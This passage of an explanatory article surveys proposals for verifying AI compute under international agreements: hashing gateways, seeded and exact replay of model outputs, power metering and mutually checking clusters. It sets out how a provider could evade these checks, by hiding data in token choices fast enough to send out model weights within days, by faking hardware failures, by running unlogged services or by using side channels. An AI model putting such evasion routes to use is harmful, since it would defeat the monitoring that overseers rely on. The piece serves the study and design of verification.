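2. It hashes the contents of the packets and sends the verifier only the hashes. The provider keeps the contents.
3. At any later time, the verifier picks some hashes at random and demands the matching contents.
4. A secure facility compares the contents with the hashes and replays the computation that supposedly produced them.

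A provider that can't supply matching contents fails the challenge immediately. Some header fields must be unpredictable for security, so both parties commit to random numbers, then reveal and combine them. The provider also gets a copy of the outgoing hashes through an optical splitter, a passive piece of glass fibre, and recomputes them to confirm that the verifier receives nothing else.

The provider has to store a lot of data. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens per second. If the service wraps each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, the cluster sends 80 gigabytes per second, or about 7 petabytes per day. They still expect storage to be a negligible share of a data centre's cost.

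With approximate replay, the largest remaining leak is in the tokens. Using a figure of about 0.1 bits per token from tests by Rinberg and colleagues, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the tokens could hide 40 megabits of data per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The earlier estimate of more than 200 days assumed a terabyte of traffic a day, and the cluster in the new calculation produces roughly 70 times as much text. A provider could also fake hardware failures and send data by choosing where to cut off each reply, but this would carry only about a kilobit a day. Exact replay would close the leak in the tokens, so it matters far more here than in a commercial audit.

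In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, Petrie and Mühlhäuser (2026) propose measuring this leak. All traffic again passes through a device that records commitments, this time to encrypted data. The provider must then show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts a randomly chosen output well. A token predicted with probability p can carry about −log₂ p bits of unexplained information. Knowing the seed can raise p from 10% to 99%, which reduces that amount from 3.3 bits to 0.014 and leaves little room in the output for the results of undeclared work.

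Three proposed methods would let a verifier check a model's output without exposing secrets. In the first, the provider recomputes the output on its own machines, inside an enclosure where the verifier controls what goes in and out. In the second, the verifier supplies the machines and the provider controls the enclosure. The third is a zero-knowledge proof, which needs no enclosure but takes much more computation.

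### Outputs that never reach the log

A provider can pass every replay and still run a second, unlogged service. Commercial customers can help expose this if they receive a signed receipt for each reply and check that it appears in the log. The receipt has to fix the terms of the check, including the tolerance, in advance. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) acknowledges that, in its protocol, whoever records a run could choose the tolerance after seeing the output, or describe one run in two ways. To prevent this, the party that requested or dispatched the run would have to sign a commitment, which the protocol doesn't yet define.

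Receipts don't help when a company or government uses its own model, because no outside customer will notice a missing entry. The gateway records only the traffic that passes through it, and radio signals or power lines could carry data around it. An operator can also run undeclared work inside the data centre and send out only the conclusion, which can be a single bit if the answer is yes or no. Cankaya and colleagues accept that nobody can block every bit, and they leave hidden work inside the data centre to other checks, such as monitoring the links between its chips.

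Power meters could help detect undeclared work, since it uses electricity too. The verifier can replay declared work on its own hardware to measure how much energy it needs, then compare this with the meter reading. Replay removes only part of the uncertainty, because the verifier can't measure the energy use of work it has never seen, as *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out, and the provider can choose number formats and data that reduce the energy hidden work needs.

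### Whose computer runs the replay?

Rival states would struggle to agree on a computer they both trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, June 2026) notes that researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

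Cankaya proposes using at least three small clusters, one trusted by the provider, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters all replay the same data inside the provider's data centre, and no result leaves unless their results match. Each party can run the heavy computation on ordinary GPUs it doesn't trust, because a much simpler device gives the GPUs the inputs but not the claimed output, and makes the comparison itself. A sabotaged GPU therefore can't just return the claimed output. The clusters must still produce identical results, which on different chips requires emulating the original rounding.

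This arrangement also has to protect users' conversations and the provider's weights. Only hashes and a minimal verdict leave the building, but some of the hardware that processes the secrets belongs to the verifier. Cankaya concedes that a leak of even a few bits from this hardware could matter. The verifier's device could also give a wrong answer on purpose, and the resulting disagreement would signal one bit, so the parties would need to agree on a maximum number of faults. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* describes a check meant to reveal less. It tests for a property that ordinary inference has and large training runs lack, so it could enforce a ban on training but not on particular uses.

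The hardest objection concerns what to do when a check fails, since a mismatch could mean cheating, a random memory error or a bug in the checking software. The threat of detection won't deter a provider that can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. Cankaya proposes testing the system to learn what false alarms it typically produces, then agreeing on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of error or malice. The draft doesn't specify what the investigation would involve, because that is partly a political question.

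When Naci Cankaya posted the draft on the forum LessWrong, a commenter replied that politics can't settle this, because the detector's false-alarm rate limits what any investigation could attribute. The arithmetic supports the commenter. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day, and at three million checks a day with one false alarm per million, the rivals would have about 1,100 unexplained alarms a year to discuss. That could be far too many for a treaty, even though the same rate would be excellent for a commercial service.

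### What exists so far

The replay methods are much further along than the equipment that would make the records complete.

| Component | State of development |
|---|---|
| Seeded replay with a tolerance | Working code for vLLM, tested on open-weight models |
| Exact replay on matching GPUs | Tested on unmodified inference engines |
| Emulation of a GPU on a CPU | Full forward pass matched for one 4-billion-parameter model |
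| Gateway that hashes all traffic | Software simulation at about 39 megabits per second |
| Clusters that check each other's replays | Design only |
| Petrie and Mühlhäuser's system | Design and a plan for a prototype |

The simulated gateway would have to run about 2,500 times faster to handle one typical 100-gigabit link. Other researchers have already cleaned packet headers at such speeds with a programmable switch, so Cankaya and colleagues don't consider speed a serious obstacle. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), however, classifies two related schemes, replay of training on a jointly trusted cluster and tamper-proof monitoring processors, as needing further research and development.

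Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical measures until such research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start much sooner. They could also uncover a secret data centre, whose outputs would not reach a replay server.
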